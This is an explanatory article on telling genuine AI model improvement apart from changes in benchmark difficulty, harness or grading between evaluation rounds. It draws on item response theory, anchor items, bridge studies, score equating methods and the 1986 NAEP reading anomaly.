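# Telling real improvement from changes in task difficulty in AI evaluation

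## Why a changed score does not show a changed model

AI evaluation is the practice of setting AI systems tasks and scoring what they do. Evaluators repeat it as systems change, for example by testing a model in spring and its successor in autumn, and they read the difference between the two scores as progress or decline. Each scored task or question is an item, and each occasion of testing is a round, with its own items, systems and conditions. The items seldom stay the same from one round to the next. Evaluators retire questions that every model now solves, replace questions whose answers have spread online, and write harder ones, so the later score comes from a different test.

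Exam boards face the same problem whenever they set a new paper, and psychometricians, who study how to measure people's abilities through tests, have worked on it for generations. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) borrows their distinction between scoring and measuring. The height of a mercury column is a score, a number read off an instrument. It measures temperature because physicists understand how mercury expands with heat. A model's share of correct answers is likewise just a score until the evaluator knows how it depends on the model and on the items. Psychometricians describe that dependence with two quantities on a common scale. Ability is the level of skill that a statistical model infers from a system's responses. Difficulty is the point on the ability scale at which a system has an even chance of solving the item. A lower score can come from a weaker model or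 from harder items, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

### A better model with a lower score

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, some easy and some hard, and the evaluator changes the mix between rounds.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, old model | 60 tasks, 90% solved | 40 tasks, 40% solved | 70.0% |
| Round 2, new model | 30 tasks, 93% solved | 70 tasks, 50% solved | 62.9% |

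In round 1, the old model solves 54 easy tasks and 16 hard ones, for a score of 70. In round 2, the new model solves, on average, 27.9 easy tasks and 35 hard ones, for a score of 62.9. The score falls by 7.1 points even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

Calculating what the new model would have scored on the old task mix separates the two causes of the fall. That score is 75.8 (93% of 60 plus 50% of 40). The change of model therefore added 5.8 points, from 70 to 75.8, and the change of task mix removed 12.9, from 75.8 to 62.9, for a net fall of 7.1 points.

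The split depends on whether the mix or the model is changed first. The old model scores 55 on the new mix, so if the mix is changed first, it accounts for −15 points and the model for +7.9. Both splits are valid. The model's gain is larger in this one because the new model's lead is greater on hard tasks, and the new mix has more of them. An evaluator who reports "the model's share" of a change therefore has to name the mix it refers to. A change in mix can also make a worse model look better. If the better model had been tested first on the 30/70 mix, and the worse one second on the 60/40 mix, the score would have risen by 7.1 points even though performance fell on every kind of task.

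In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 3.0 of its Intelligence Index with version 4.0. The index is a weighted average of results from a common set of tests that the company runs on most available models. Aigazine had listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, at 73 on the old version. The news site The Decoder reported a score of 50 on the new one. That drop came from the change of index, not from a loss of skill. The revision also shifted different models' scores by different amounts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had led Claude Opus 4.5 by three points on the old version and trailed it by one on the new, so no single subtraction converts old scores into new ones. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models with their index scores, records the date of each data pull and checks the index version before updating anything.

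The gap between two models also depends on the mix of tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index to version 5 in October, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download now or will be able to soon) grew from 3 points to 12. One of the changes was to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. The index dropped the 30 questions that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts and now scores only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra solves 72% of those 40, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, solves 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both also solve the 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and about 69% on the full set, a gap of about 15 points.

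*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a model's score on a benchmark, meaning a set of items for comparing models. The score is the average of the model's success rates at each level of difficulty, weighted by how many items sit at that level. Two models that tie on easy items and differ on hard ones will therefore score nearly the same on an easy benchmark. The paper also bounds how much the gap between two models on a benchmark can differ from their gap on the mix of difficulties the evaluator cares about. If the gap at each level of difficulty changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the two overall gaps differ by at most L times the average distance items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other.

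One study estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. In 10 of the 25, the distance between the distribution of difficulties and an even spread was 0.10 or more. The study uses an even spread as the default for evaluators who do not know which difficulties matter. An uneven benchmark is not worse if the difficulties in real use are uneven in the same way.

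### Equal gains in ability, unequal gains in points

Even with the same items in both rounds, percentage points are a poor unit for improvement. Psychometricians usually work with the odds of success, the chance of solving an item divided by the chance of failing it. A model that solves 90% of items has odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit, the usual unit for ability and difficulty. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together. In the simplest of these, the logit of success is ability minus difficulty, so a gain of half a logit in ability multiplies the odds by about 1.65 on every item. The resulting change in percentage points depends on where the model starts.

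| Share solved before | Share solved after a gain of half a logit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

In the two-mix example, the new model gained 3 percentage points on easy tasks and 10 on hard ones, which are gains of 0.39 and 0.41 in logits. A single rise in ability of about 0.4 logits accounts for both, even though the percentages suggest that the model improved mostly at hard tasks. This interpretation is only as reliable as the statistical model's fit. For instance, guessing alone scores about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, so success rates do not fall towards zero as items get harder, and the plain logit misdescribes weak models.

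The bottom rows of the table show the ceiling effect, the loss of visible differences when most scores lie near the maximum. A model at 99% that gains half a logit solves four more items in a thousand, and a few wrong answer keys can hide that gain. An item separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, so easy items contribute less and less to a benchmark as the strongest models improve (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index because models had saturated it. VentureBeat similarly described the drop from 73 to 50 in January as a recalibration to restore headroom. Evaluators can replace old items to make real gains visible again, but the new scores are then not comparable with the old ones.

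A benchmark can also miss gains at lower difficulties. Sun and colleagues consider a model that improves only within some band of difficulty. If the benchmark has no items in that band, the model's score may not change. They prove that, in the worst case, no number of repeated runs will reveal an improvement narrower than the widest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items. This would not happen if a single number described the model's ability, because a rise in that number would help on every item. How well one number can describe a model's ability therefore depends on whether real training gains are local or general, which is an empirical question.

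### What else can change between rounds

Besides the model, the most obvious thing that can change is the mix of items, but single items can also change while the mix stays the same. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tests models on reworded benchmark problems, after a check that a reader who saw only the new version would reach the same answer. "Half an hour" may replace "30 minutes", but no quantity or condition may change. The paper reports that this rewording flips some results between right and wrong. An item can also become outdated without anyone editing it. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compares the answer keys of well-known factual benchmarks with current facts and finds that some are out of date. A newer model with more current knowledge then loses marks on those items for giving the correct answer.

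Revising a test's questions also changes scores. When Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, it dropped saturated and public questions, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. Those models may have learned the public questions, or the new questions may have happened to suit them badly, and we cannot tell which from the scores.

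Faulty items can reorder a leaderboard, but probably by less than Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*. They report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, are faulty, and that removing them raises DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 94.6% and lifts it from ninth to second of eleven models. Removal alone cannot raise the score that much, because a model with 80.9% on the whole set can reach at most 88.7% once 8.8% of the items are removed, which would put it seventh.

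A score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, tools and prompts through which a model runs on a task. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, varies by up to 30 percentage points between harnesses. Settings matter on a similar scale. Changing only the reasoning effort, from low to maximum, raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on Artificial Analysis's index from 35 to 58, a difference as large as GPT-5.2's drop between index versions.

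The scoring of a test can change while the model and the test items stay the same, especially when a language model does the grading. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for three of its tests and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. This suggests that the effect is small when a careful evaluator makes the change and announces it. Unannounced changes are harder to interpret. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a grader is often a commercial service whose provider can update it without notice, and that an evaluator who then sees scores drop cannot tell whether the system got worse or the grader got stricter. The final calculation can also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis changed only the method of fitting ratings in one of its tests, the ratings moved, though the order of models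 stayed largely the same.

Finally, a score may change because of the people who use the system or judge its answers. If a study of programmers is repeated, the second group of volunteers may be more skilled, or the same volunteers may have had practice. Truong and colleagues give the example of a school district that introduces an AI tutor, which adapts the difficulty of its questions to each pupil. By the end of the year, the pupils answer more questions correctly. They may have learned a great deal, but the tutor may also have been choosing easier questions, or have learned to keep pupils engaged without teaching them much.

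### The identification problem

The two-mix example gave a clear answer because it assumed that an easy task in round 2 is as easy as an easy task in round 1. Suppose instead that the evaluator wrote all new tasks for round 2, and that "easy" and "hard" are only the writers' labels. The old model solved 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard tasks in the first set, and the new model solved 93% and 50% in the second. Ability may have risen by 0.4 logits while the tasks stayed as hard as they were. Or ability may not have changed, and both kinds of task became 0.4 logits easier. Or ability may have fallen by 1 logit while the tasks became 1.4 logits easier. All three explanations predict the same 93% and 50%.

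Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different values of the unknown quantities fit the data equally well, no matter how much data is collected. Success depends on ability minus difficulty, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty in round 2 leaves every predicted response unchanged. Adding more new tasks or new models would not help, because each brings its own unknown difficulty or ability. If every model and every task may change between rounds, scores alone cannot separate changes in ability from changes in difficulty. The evaluator has to keep something fixed, such as anchor items that appear unchanged in both rounds or reference models that run in both, or assume something, for example that both sets of tasks are random draws from one pool.

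The tutor makes scores even harder to interpret because the questions a pupil sees depend on that pupil's earlier answers. The pupil's ability may also change during a session, through feedback and practice, as well as between sessions. Truong and colleagues argue that separating these two kinds of change generally requires constraints from the study's design. The evaluator can include questions that give no feedback, or vary the length of sessions and the gaps between them. Assuming that ability changes smoothly between sessions also helps, but the result then depends partly on that assumption.

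Every comparison over time depends on some such choice, stated or not. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) compared the capability of models on sale between early 2024 and October 2026. They could not use the Artificial Analysis index as it stood, because the company rescales it whenever it revises the benchmarks. Instead, they fitted an IRT model to the separate benchmark results and treated each model version's capability as a property of its weights that does not change with time. This assumption is hard to dispute for weights in a file. It is less secure for a model that a company serves under a constant name, since the company can change the instructions, default settings or weights without changing the name.

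## Deciding what to hold fixed between rounds

An evaluator has to decide what "the model" covers before claiming that it improved. It could be the bare model, with the weights run under settings the evaluator chooses. It could also be the model and its harness, which is what a company adopts when it buys a coding agent, or the deployed product, with whatever instructions, tools and default settings users get at the time of testing.

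To test a claim about the model alone, the evaluator keeps the harness, prompts, grader and token budget (the amount of text a model may process or produce on a task) the same in both rounds, so that only the weights differ. To test a claim about a model with its harness, the evaluator fixes only the tasks, budget and grading, and each developer can set up its own system. A gain may then come entirely from better tools, so the evaluator should not credit it to the weights. To test a product, the evaluator uses the same interface as its users, keeps the default settings and dates the result, because past versions of the product can't be tested later.

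A company could make its product much better for users between two rounds without changing the model's weights, for example by raising the default reasoning effort.

### Keeping the items

The evaluator then chooses what will connect the rounds. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, classifies educational testing designs by who takes which test. AI evaluators can adapt several of these designs and can also rerun old models.

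| Connection | What the evaluator assumes | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| The same items in both rounds | Every item works as it did before | Items leak, go out of date or become too easy |
| Anchor items in a changed test | The anchors work as before and represent the whole test | The anchors must stay secret and keep the same setting |
| Random assignment of comparable test takers to versions | The groups differ only by chance | Samples must be large, and both versions must run at the same time |
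| Reference models rerun on new items | The old models run as before, and the change in difficulty is the same for old and new models | Old models must stay available, and every rerun costs money |

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US federal programme that tests national samples of pupils, used nearly the same questions and procedures in its long-term trend assessments from 1988 to the end of the 1990s. But the difficulty of a question can change even when its wording doesn't. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, describes a question about acid rain that appeared in four science assessments between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain had been in the news and not because pupils knew more science. The difficulty of benchmark questions can change faster, because a published question and its answer may enter the next model's training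 data.

Anchor questions let the evaluator replace most of the test. If the new model solves more of the anchors than the old one, its ability has probably risen, and its results on the other questions then show how hard those are. Kolen recommends that the anchors cover the full content of the test and that their surroundings stay constant. Suppose all the anchors are arithmetic problems and the new model has improved only at geometry. It will do no better on the anchors, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the new geometry problems are easier than the old ones.

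A handful of anchors also makes the comparison too noisy. If an old and a new model each try 20 anchors once and solve about half, the measured gap between them has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.63 logits, which is larger than the 0.4-logit gain in the two-mix example. With 200 anchors, the standard error is about 0.2 logits.

The statistical methods for anchoring are reasonably good. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods of converting scores, using real candidates' answers to 1,000 exams. They split each exam into two forms that shared 18% to 40% of their content, and many of the methods were about equally accurate. But they made the two forms after candidates had sat the whole exam, so an anchor could not have changed position or become widely known between one form and the other, as it can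 when rounds are a year or two apart.

### The reading results of 1986

NAEP had this problem in 1986, when it tested about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 in reading and other subjects. Haertel (2016) recounts in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the estimated reading performance of 17-year-olds had fallen too sharply since 1984 to be credible. The estimate for 9-year-olds had fallen less, and the estimate for 13-year-olds had risen slightly.

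Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, suspected the data because the 13-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline. NAEP's staff looked for a cause in the sampling, the statistics, the types of question and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing. Lapointe called all of these "blind alleys". In their technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes NAEP had made to the assessment itself as a cause, and they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

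Pupils in 1986 answered questions from 1984, but the questions appeared at different places in the booklets and next to different questions. NAEP's *Context Effects*, a page of the programme's technical documentation, also mentions changes in time pressure. An expert panel under Edward Haertel found that the 1986 test also took place 22 days earlier in the year and that pupils had to answer more questions about their background (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*).

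A question's place in a test and the questions around it can affect its difficulty a good deal. According to the National Academies' *Environment for Embedding*, a question tends to be harder at the end of a long test than at the end of a short one, and a question on Pythagoras's theorem may be easier among similar questions. The size of these effects varies so much between studies that nobody can predict it for a particular test.

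The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high. Stiffer graduation requirements and other 1983 reforms may have led more students to leave school early for a time. If most of them were weak readers, the 17-year-olds who stayed and took the test were a stronger group than usual.

One of the panel's 15 members disagreed. Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, argued that the declines were real and came from changes in teaching. Schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children the links between letters and sounds, and she thought this might have harmed weak readers among the 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a drop. The gap between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, as Chall's explanation would predict, but this did not settle the argument because most of the panel thought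 the changes to the test had also hurt weaker pupils most.

In 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 tests to samples of pupils. If comparable pupils do worse on one test than on the other, the difference comes from the tests, and analysts can subtract it from the apparent drop in reading scores between 1984 and 1986. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988, as Rothman reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Zwick and colleagues thought the change in the questions' setting probably explained the large drop.

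This is strong evidence that Chall's explanation doesn't account for most of the drop, because a change in teaching is unlikely to harm pupils across the country and then stop within two years. There could still have been a small real decline. The subtraction also assumes that the change of test affected pupils as much in 1988 as in 1986. Zwick and colleagues wrote that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend. Two years later, Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, still attributed the drop only "in part" to the order and context of the questions.

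Albert Beaton drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) describes it as a guiding rule for NAEP. The programme's documentation recommends keeping test forms, timing and conditions identical for any items that measure change. NAEP keeps the same questions together in blocks and replaces only a few blocks after each assessment.

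Evaluators can remove the effects of position and neighbouring questions by giving the model each item in a fresh session. These effects return when an agent works through several tasks in one session, or when earlier tasks fill up its memory. A tighter token or time limit can also lower scores, just as giving students less time in an exam would.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

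The 1988 repeat was what NAEP calls a bridge study. When a procedure has to change, staff run the old and new versions in the same period, usually with a smaller sample for the old one, and measure the difference. In 2004, for example, NAEP stopped using audio tapes to pace its long-term trend tests, updated reading passages and allowed new accommodations for pupils with disabilities. Haertel writes that the two versions gave results only a few points apart, and NAEP continued the trend.

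A bridge study needs comparable groups, and random assignment is the surest way to get them. When NAEP has equivalent random samples, it prefers to link scores through them rather than through common items, because linking through common items requires them to measure exactly the same thing even when their setting changes. Equivalent groups also make scores easier to convert. Benton and Carroll call equating with equivalent groups "largely solved", but see no clear best method when the groups differ and only anchor items connect them.

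A study of people who work with AI can randomly assign half the participants to the old tasks and half to the new ones. A comparison of models can instead give every model both sets. Random assignment does not suit models because they are few and very unequal in ability. If chance put the three strongest models on the same set, that set would look easy.

The same approach works for a new harness. The evaluator runs a few unchanged models under both the old and new harnesses in the same week and measures how much their scores change. The models should differ in strength and come from more than one developer, since a new harness may raise some models' scores and lower others'.

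### Rerunning old models on new items

Schools can give both versions of a test to the same pupils, but pupils get tired and learn from the first version, so testers often have half the group take each version first. NAEP's trends always compare different groups of pupils, because nobody can retest the 17-year-olds of 1984 at that age. An AI model with fixed weights does not have these problems. Testing does not change its weights, and evaluators can give it tests written after its release. They only have to make sure that the harness keeps no notes, files or saved answers from earlier runs.

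If all the tasks in round 2 are new, the new model's score of 62.9 in the two-mix example is equally consistent with a rise, a fall or no change in ability. Running the old model on the new tasks can resolve this ambiguity, because the three explanations predict quite different scores for it.

| What happened between the rounds | Old model, new easy tasks | Old model, new hard tasks | Old model's score |
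|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rose by 0.4 logits and the tasks stayed as hard | 90% | 40% | 55 |
| Ability stayed the same and the tasks became 0.4 logits easier | 93% | 50% | 63 |
| Ability fell by 1 logit and the tasks became 1.4 logits easier | 97% | 73% | 80 |

If the old model scores 55, the new one is 7.9 points better on this mix. The evaluator does not have to assume anything about how difficulty changed, because both models were scored on the same test.

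An evaluator who uses the old model to put the two tests on one scale, perhaps to compare the new model with others that took only the first test, assumes that the change in difficulty is the same for all of these models. It may not be. Tasks that need long chains of tool calls could be very hard for a model whose training included little tool use, and ordinary for its successor. A model is also a poor reference if the evaluator picked the new items because that model had failed them. Those items will tend to hit its particular weaknesses, so every other model will look better by comparison.

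A company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service, and evaluators can then no longer rerun that model to compare new rounds with old ones. Open-weight models are safer references because the evaluator can keep a copy of the weights and the software that runs them. A company can also change a model's weights without changing its name, so the evaluator should use a dated version where one exists.

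Default settings may also change even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the company has raised the reference model's default reasoning effort since round 1. The model will do better in round 2, so the new items will look easier than they are and the new model's lead will look smaller. The evaluator should set every available option explicitly. Rerunning the reference model on some of the old items is also useful. If its score on them has changed by more than chance would explain, the model or the conditions have changed.

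Old models eventually become too weak to be useful as references. If a reference model solves half of 100 new items, their difficulty can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.2 logits. If it solves only one, the standard error is about 1 logit. If it solves none, the evaluator learns only that the items are hard for it, since its true success rate could be anything up to about 3%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping several reference models of different strengths and replacing the weakest over time, always with some overlap from one round to the next. Each overlap links two rounds, and errors accumulate across the links. Four independent links with an error of 0.1 logits each give a total error of 0.2.

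When nothing connects two rounds, an AI evaluator could follow the gap between two models instead of their absolute level. Kolen reports that the statistician Harvey Goldstein suggested this approach for trends in schools, using the gap between groups such as boys and girls. But the gap between models also depends on the mix of tasks, as the October revision of the Artificial Analysis index showed.

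### What to record in each round

Most of these checks need records from the earlier round, and an average score is not enough.

| Record | Why the evaluator will need it |
|---|---|
| The response and score for every item | To compare the rounds on shared items and to remove faulty ones from both |
| Every attempt, including crashes and timeouts | To estimate chance variation and to check that both rounds allowed the same number of tries |
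| Model version, settings and date | To know whether a rerun uses the same system |
| Harness version, tools and full prompts | To recreate the conditions |
| Token and time budgets, and how much the model used | To tell a model that could not solve an item from one that ran out of budget |
| Grader version and instructions | To grade saved answers from both rounds in the same way |

Saved responses are especially useful when the grader changes, because the evaluator can have the new grader mark them. This takes less compute than running the models again and works even for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

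*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing item-level records by default, in a common format. Every benchmark run already produces these records, but evaluators usually discard them after computing the average. To show that a common format is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, and also records the model's settings and one or more scores.

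One of the paper's analyses covers a set of simple deduction puzzles about which animal a character fears. The puzzles fell into three groups by how models performed on them, and the groups largely matched the correct answer. Almost all the puzzles with the answer "wolf" were in one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" were in another. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name. A later model could score higher because that tendency changed, without reasoning any better, and the average score would not reveal this.

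Item-level records alone do not connect two rounds. The paper compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a revision meant to be harder. The later models still scored higher. The two groups have no models in common, and the paper warns that its difficulty figures for the two tests are not comparable. Running some of the older models on MMLU-Pro would connect the two rounds.

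The main objections to publishing item-level data are the extra work and the risk of contamination. Publication requires no new model runs, but somebody has to convert and check the data and maintain the archive. On contamination, the paper argues that public records help developers filter test items out of their training data and help outsiders check whether they did. It also allows for restricted access and delayed release. A delay matters most for anchor items, which lose their value once models have trained on them, so an evaluator should publish the rest of the data first and withhold the anchors until it stops using them.

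## Converting scores from one test version to another

Rerunning an old model on new items gives a direct comparison, but evaluators often have old-version scores for dozens of models and can rerun only a few of them. To use the other scores, they need a rule that converts a score on one version into the corresponding score on the other. Psychometricians call this conversion equating when both versions follow the same specification. Linking is the broader term for placing results from any two tests on one scale.

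Suppose an evaluator runs a set of reference models on both versions. The reference models average 60 on the old version, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of 10, and 50 on the new version, with a standard deviation of 12. A new model scores 62 on the new version. The best model of the previous round scored 66 on the old version, and its developer has since withdrawn it. Judging by the raw scores, the best available model appears to have become 4 points worse.

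### Mean, linear and equipercentile equating

Mean equating adjusts only for the difference between the averages. The reference models scored 10 points lower on the new version, so the evaluator adds 10 to every new score:

converted score = new score + (old mean − new mean) = 62 + (60 − 50) = 72

This assumes that the new version is 10 points harder for weak and strong models alike. Linear equating drops that assumption and matches the spread of the scores as well. It treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from their averages:

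converted score = old mean + (old SD ÷ new SD) × (new score − new mean) = 60 + (10/12) × (62 − 50) = 70

The new model's 62 is one standard deviation above the average on the new version, which corresponds to 70 on the old version. The withdrawn model scored 66 on the old version, so the new model is 4 points ahead after conversion, even though its raw score is 4 points lower. Mean equating would put it 6 points ahead. The size of the gain also depends on which version's scale is used. On the new version's scale, the withdrawn model's 66 converts to 57.2, and the new model leads by 4.8 points.

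Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution of scores. To convert a score of 62 on the new version, the evaluator finds the share of the reference group that scores at or below 62, then finds the score on the old version with the same share at or below it. If F(x) is the share at or below x on the new version and G(y) is the share at or below y on the old one, the converted score is G⁻¹(F(x)).

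*Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) illustrates this with two forms of a 40-question mathematics test from the ACT, a US college admissions exam. More than 3,000 students each took one form, assigned at random. A score of 20 on the second form had a percentile rank just below 50, as did a score of about 17 on the first, so Kolen treats the two as equivalent. A score of 25 on the second form corresponded to about 23 on the first. The second form was therefore about 3 points easier at a score of 20, but only about 2 points easier at 25. Linear equating gave similar results in the middle of the score range but not at the extremes.

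Mean equating is enough when scores on the two versions are equally spread out, because linear equating then gives the same result. Linear equating is enough when the two score distributions have the same shape. Otherwise the evaluator needs the equipercentile method, which requires a large sample because it estimates a separate value for every possible score, as Albano (2016) explains in *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software.

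AI evaluators rarely have a large sample of reference models. With ten reference models, percentile ranks move in steps of ten points, and a new model that beats all ten has no percentile rank to match. Linear equating can still convert that model's score, but only by extending the line past the data. In the example, a perfect 100 on the new version would convert to an impossible 101.7.

Albano also describes circle-arc equating, which avoids impossible scores and needs little data. It fixes both ends of the scale, so 0 converts to 0 and 100 to 100, and joins them with an arc through one estimated point in the middle. Here, that point comes from the average scores on the two versions.

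| Score on the new version | Mean equating | Linear equating | Circle-arc equating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 48 | 50 | 47.4 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 62 | 72 | 70 | 71.4 |
| 86 | 96 | 90 | 90.9 |
| 100 | 110 | 101.7 | 100 |

The new model beats the withdrawn one by 4 to 6 points under all three methods. The reference models add further uncertainty. If there are ten and their scores on the two versions correlate at 0.95, the converted score of 70 has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

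### When different models take each version

Sometimes older models have taken only the first version and newer models only the second, and only a set of anchor items connects the two versions.

In Kolen's example, two 100-question forms share 20 questions. Group A averages 72 on form 1, and group B averages 77 on form 2. On the shared questions, group A averages 13 correct and group B averages 15. Group B therefore scores 10 percentage points higher on the shared questions but only 5 points higher on the whole test, which suggests that form 2 is harder.

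Kolen then supposes that the Tucker method, which regresses whole-test scores on anchor scores, puts group B's lead at 4 points on either form. Group B would then have averaged 76 on form 1, so its average of 77 on form 2 means that form 2 is slightly easier, which is the opposite of the earlier conclusion from the same data.

The regression gives a smaller lead because it relies on differences within each group. A test taker who gets two more anchors right than a classmate may be partly lucky, so the regression predicts only a modest lead on the whole test. But luck mostly cancels out in the averages of two large groups, so the regression tends to understate a real difference between them.

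The Tucker method is one way to equate test forms through a combined population. The evaluator estimates how each group would have done on the form it did not take, combines the two groups, and equates the forms as if everyone had taken both. When the two groups are weighted equally, Kolen's combined group averages 74 on form 1 and 75 on form 2.

In chained equating, the evaluator converts form 2 scores to anchor scores using group B, then converts anchor scores to form 1 scores using group A, without estimating any missing scores. Suppose that whole-test scores are three times as spread out as anchor scores in both groups. Group B averaged 77 on form 2 and 15 on the anchors, so a form 2 score of 77 converts to an anchor score of 15. That is two points above group A's anchor average, so it converts to two anchor points above group A's form 1 average of 72, or 72 + 3 × 2 = 78. A 77 on form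 2 is therefore equivalent to a 78 on form 1, which makes form 2 one point harder by this method.

The two methods disagree here because anchor scores and whole-test scores are not perfectly correlated. A regression lead of 4 points implies a correlation of only 0.67. At a correlation of 0.95, regression would put group B's lead at 5.7 points, close to the 6 points from chaining. Moses reports that the methods give identical results if the correlation is perfect or the groups have the same distribution of anchor scores. Otherwise, equating through a combined population has less error when the groups are similar, and chained equating has less when they are not. Successive generations of AI models usually differ a lot, so chaining is the better default for them.

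Both methods depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Using a combined population requires that test takers with the same anchor score would do equally well on a version of the test, regardless of group. Chaining requires that the conversions to and from the anchors are the same in both groups. Both assumptions fail if the newer models have seen the anchors in training. Those models then do better on the anchors than on the rest of the test, so the new version looks harder than it is and the evaluator overstates their progress.

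A second set of anchors can help catch such errors. Moses reports that from 1994 to 2016, each new form of the SAT, another US admissions test, was linked to four old ones. If one link gives a very different conversion from the others, that link is probably faulty.

### The requirements for equating

The formulas work on any two sets of scores, even two lists of random numbers, though the converted scores would then predict nothing. Whether a conversion counts as equating therefore depends mainly on the tests.

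Moses lists six requirements. The two versions must measure the same construct, meaning the same skill or tendency, and test takers must sit them under the same conditions. They should also be equally reliable, with chance accounting for the same small share of the variation in each version's scores.

The fourth requirement is symmetry. If 62 on the new version converts to 70 on the old one, then 70 has to convert back to 62. Regression predictions do not meet this requirement, because they shrink towards the average. If scores on the two versions correlate at 0.9, the best prediction for a model with 62 on the new version is 69 on the old one. But the best prediction for a model with 69 on the old version is 59.7 on the new one.

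Equity means that no test taker has a reason to prefer one version to the other. Population invariance means that the conversion is the same whichever group the evaluator uses to estimate it. Population invariance is the easiest of the six to check with data. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced two measures of how much conversions differ between subgroups. Testing programmes often ignore a difference of less than half a reported point, because it usually disappears in rounding.

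### Lord's argument against strict equity

The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in 1980 that real tests cannot meet the equity requirement exactly. Suppose one version has 20 questions, the other has 100 of the same difficulty, and the pass mark on both is 70%. A test taker who can solve 60% of such questions passes the short version about 25% of the time and the long one about 2.5% of the time. This person is better off taking the short version, where luck matters more, while someone who can solve 80% is better off taking the long one.

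Versions of equal length have a subtler form of the same problem. Strict equity requires test takers at each level of ability to have the same distribution of scores on one version as on the other after conversion. But chance affects scores by different amounts at different levels of ability, and the pattern depends on the questions, so a single conversion cannot correct for it at every level. Lord concluded that strict equity is possible only if both versions are perfectly reliable or strictly parallel, meaning that test takers cannot tell them apart by their scores. Brennan (2010), in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*, summarizes this as equating being "either impossible or unnecessary", because real tests are never perfectly reliable and strictly parallel tests need no conversion.

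Practitioners accept most of this and still equate scores. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, recommend minimizing the need for equating by building every version from the same detailed blueprint and trying out the questions beforehand. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity a tenet rather than a requirement.

Another answer is to require a weaker form of equity. First-order equity requires only that test takers of a given ability have the same expected score on both versions after conversion. Second-order equity also requires their scores to have the same variance. Brennan shows that linear equating achieves first-order equity if the two versions are equally reliable. When the true relationship between the versions is curved, as it almost always is, longer and more reliable tests come closer to both kinds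 of equity. In Brennan's example, the average scores on two hypothetical versions differ by 7 percentage points. After equipercentile equating, the average departure from first-order equity is about 0.37 percentage points with 20 questions per version and 0.14 with 60.

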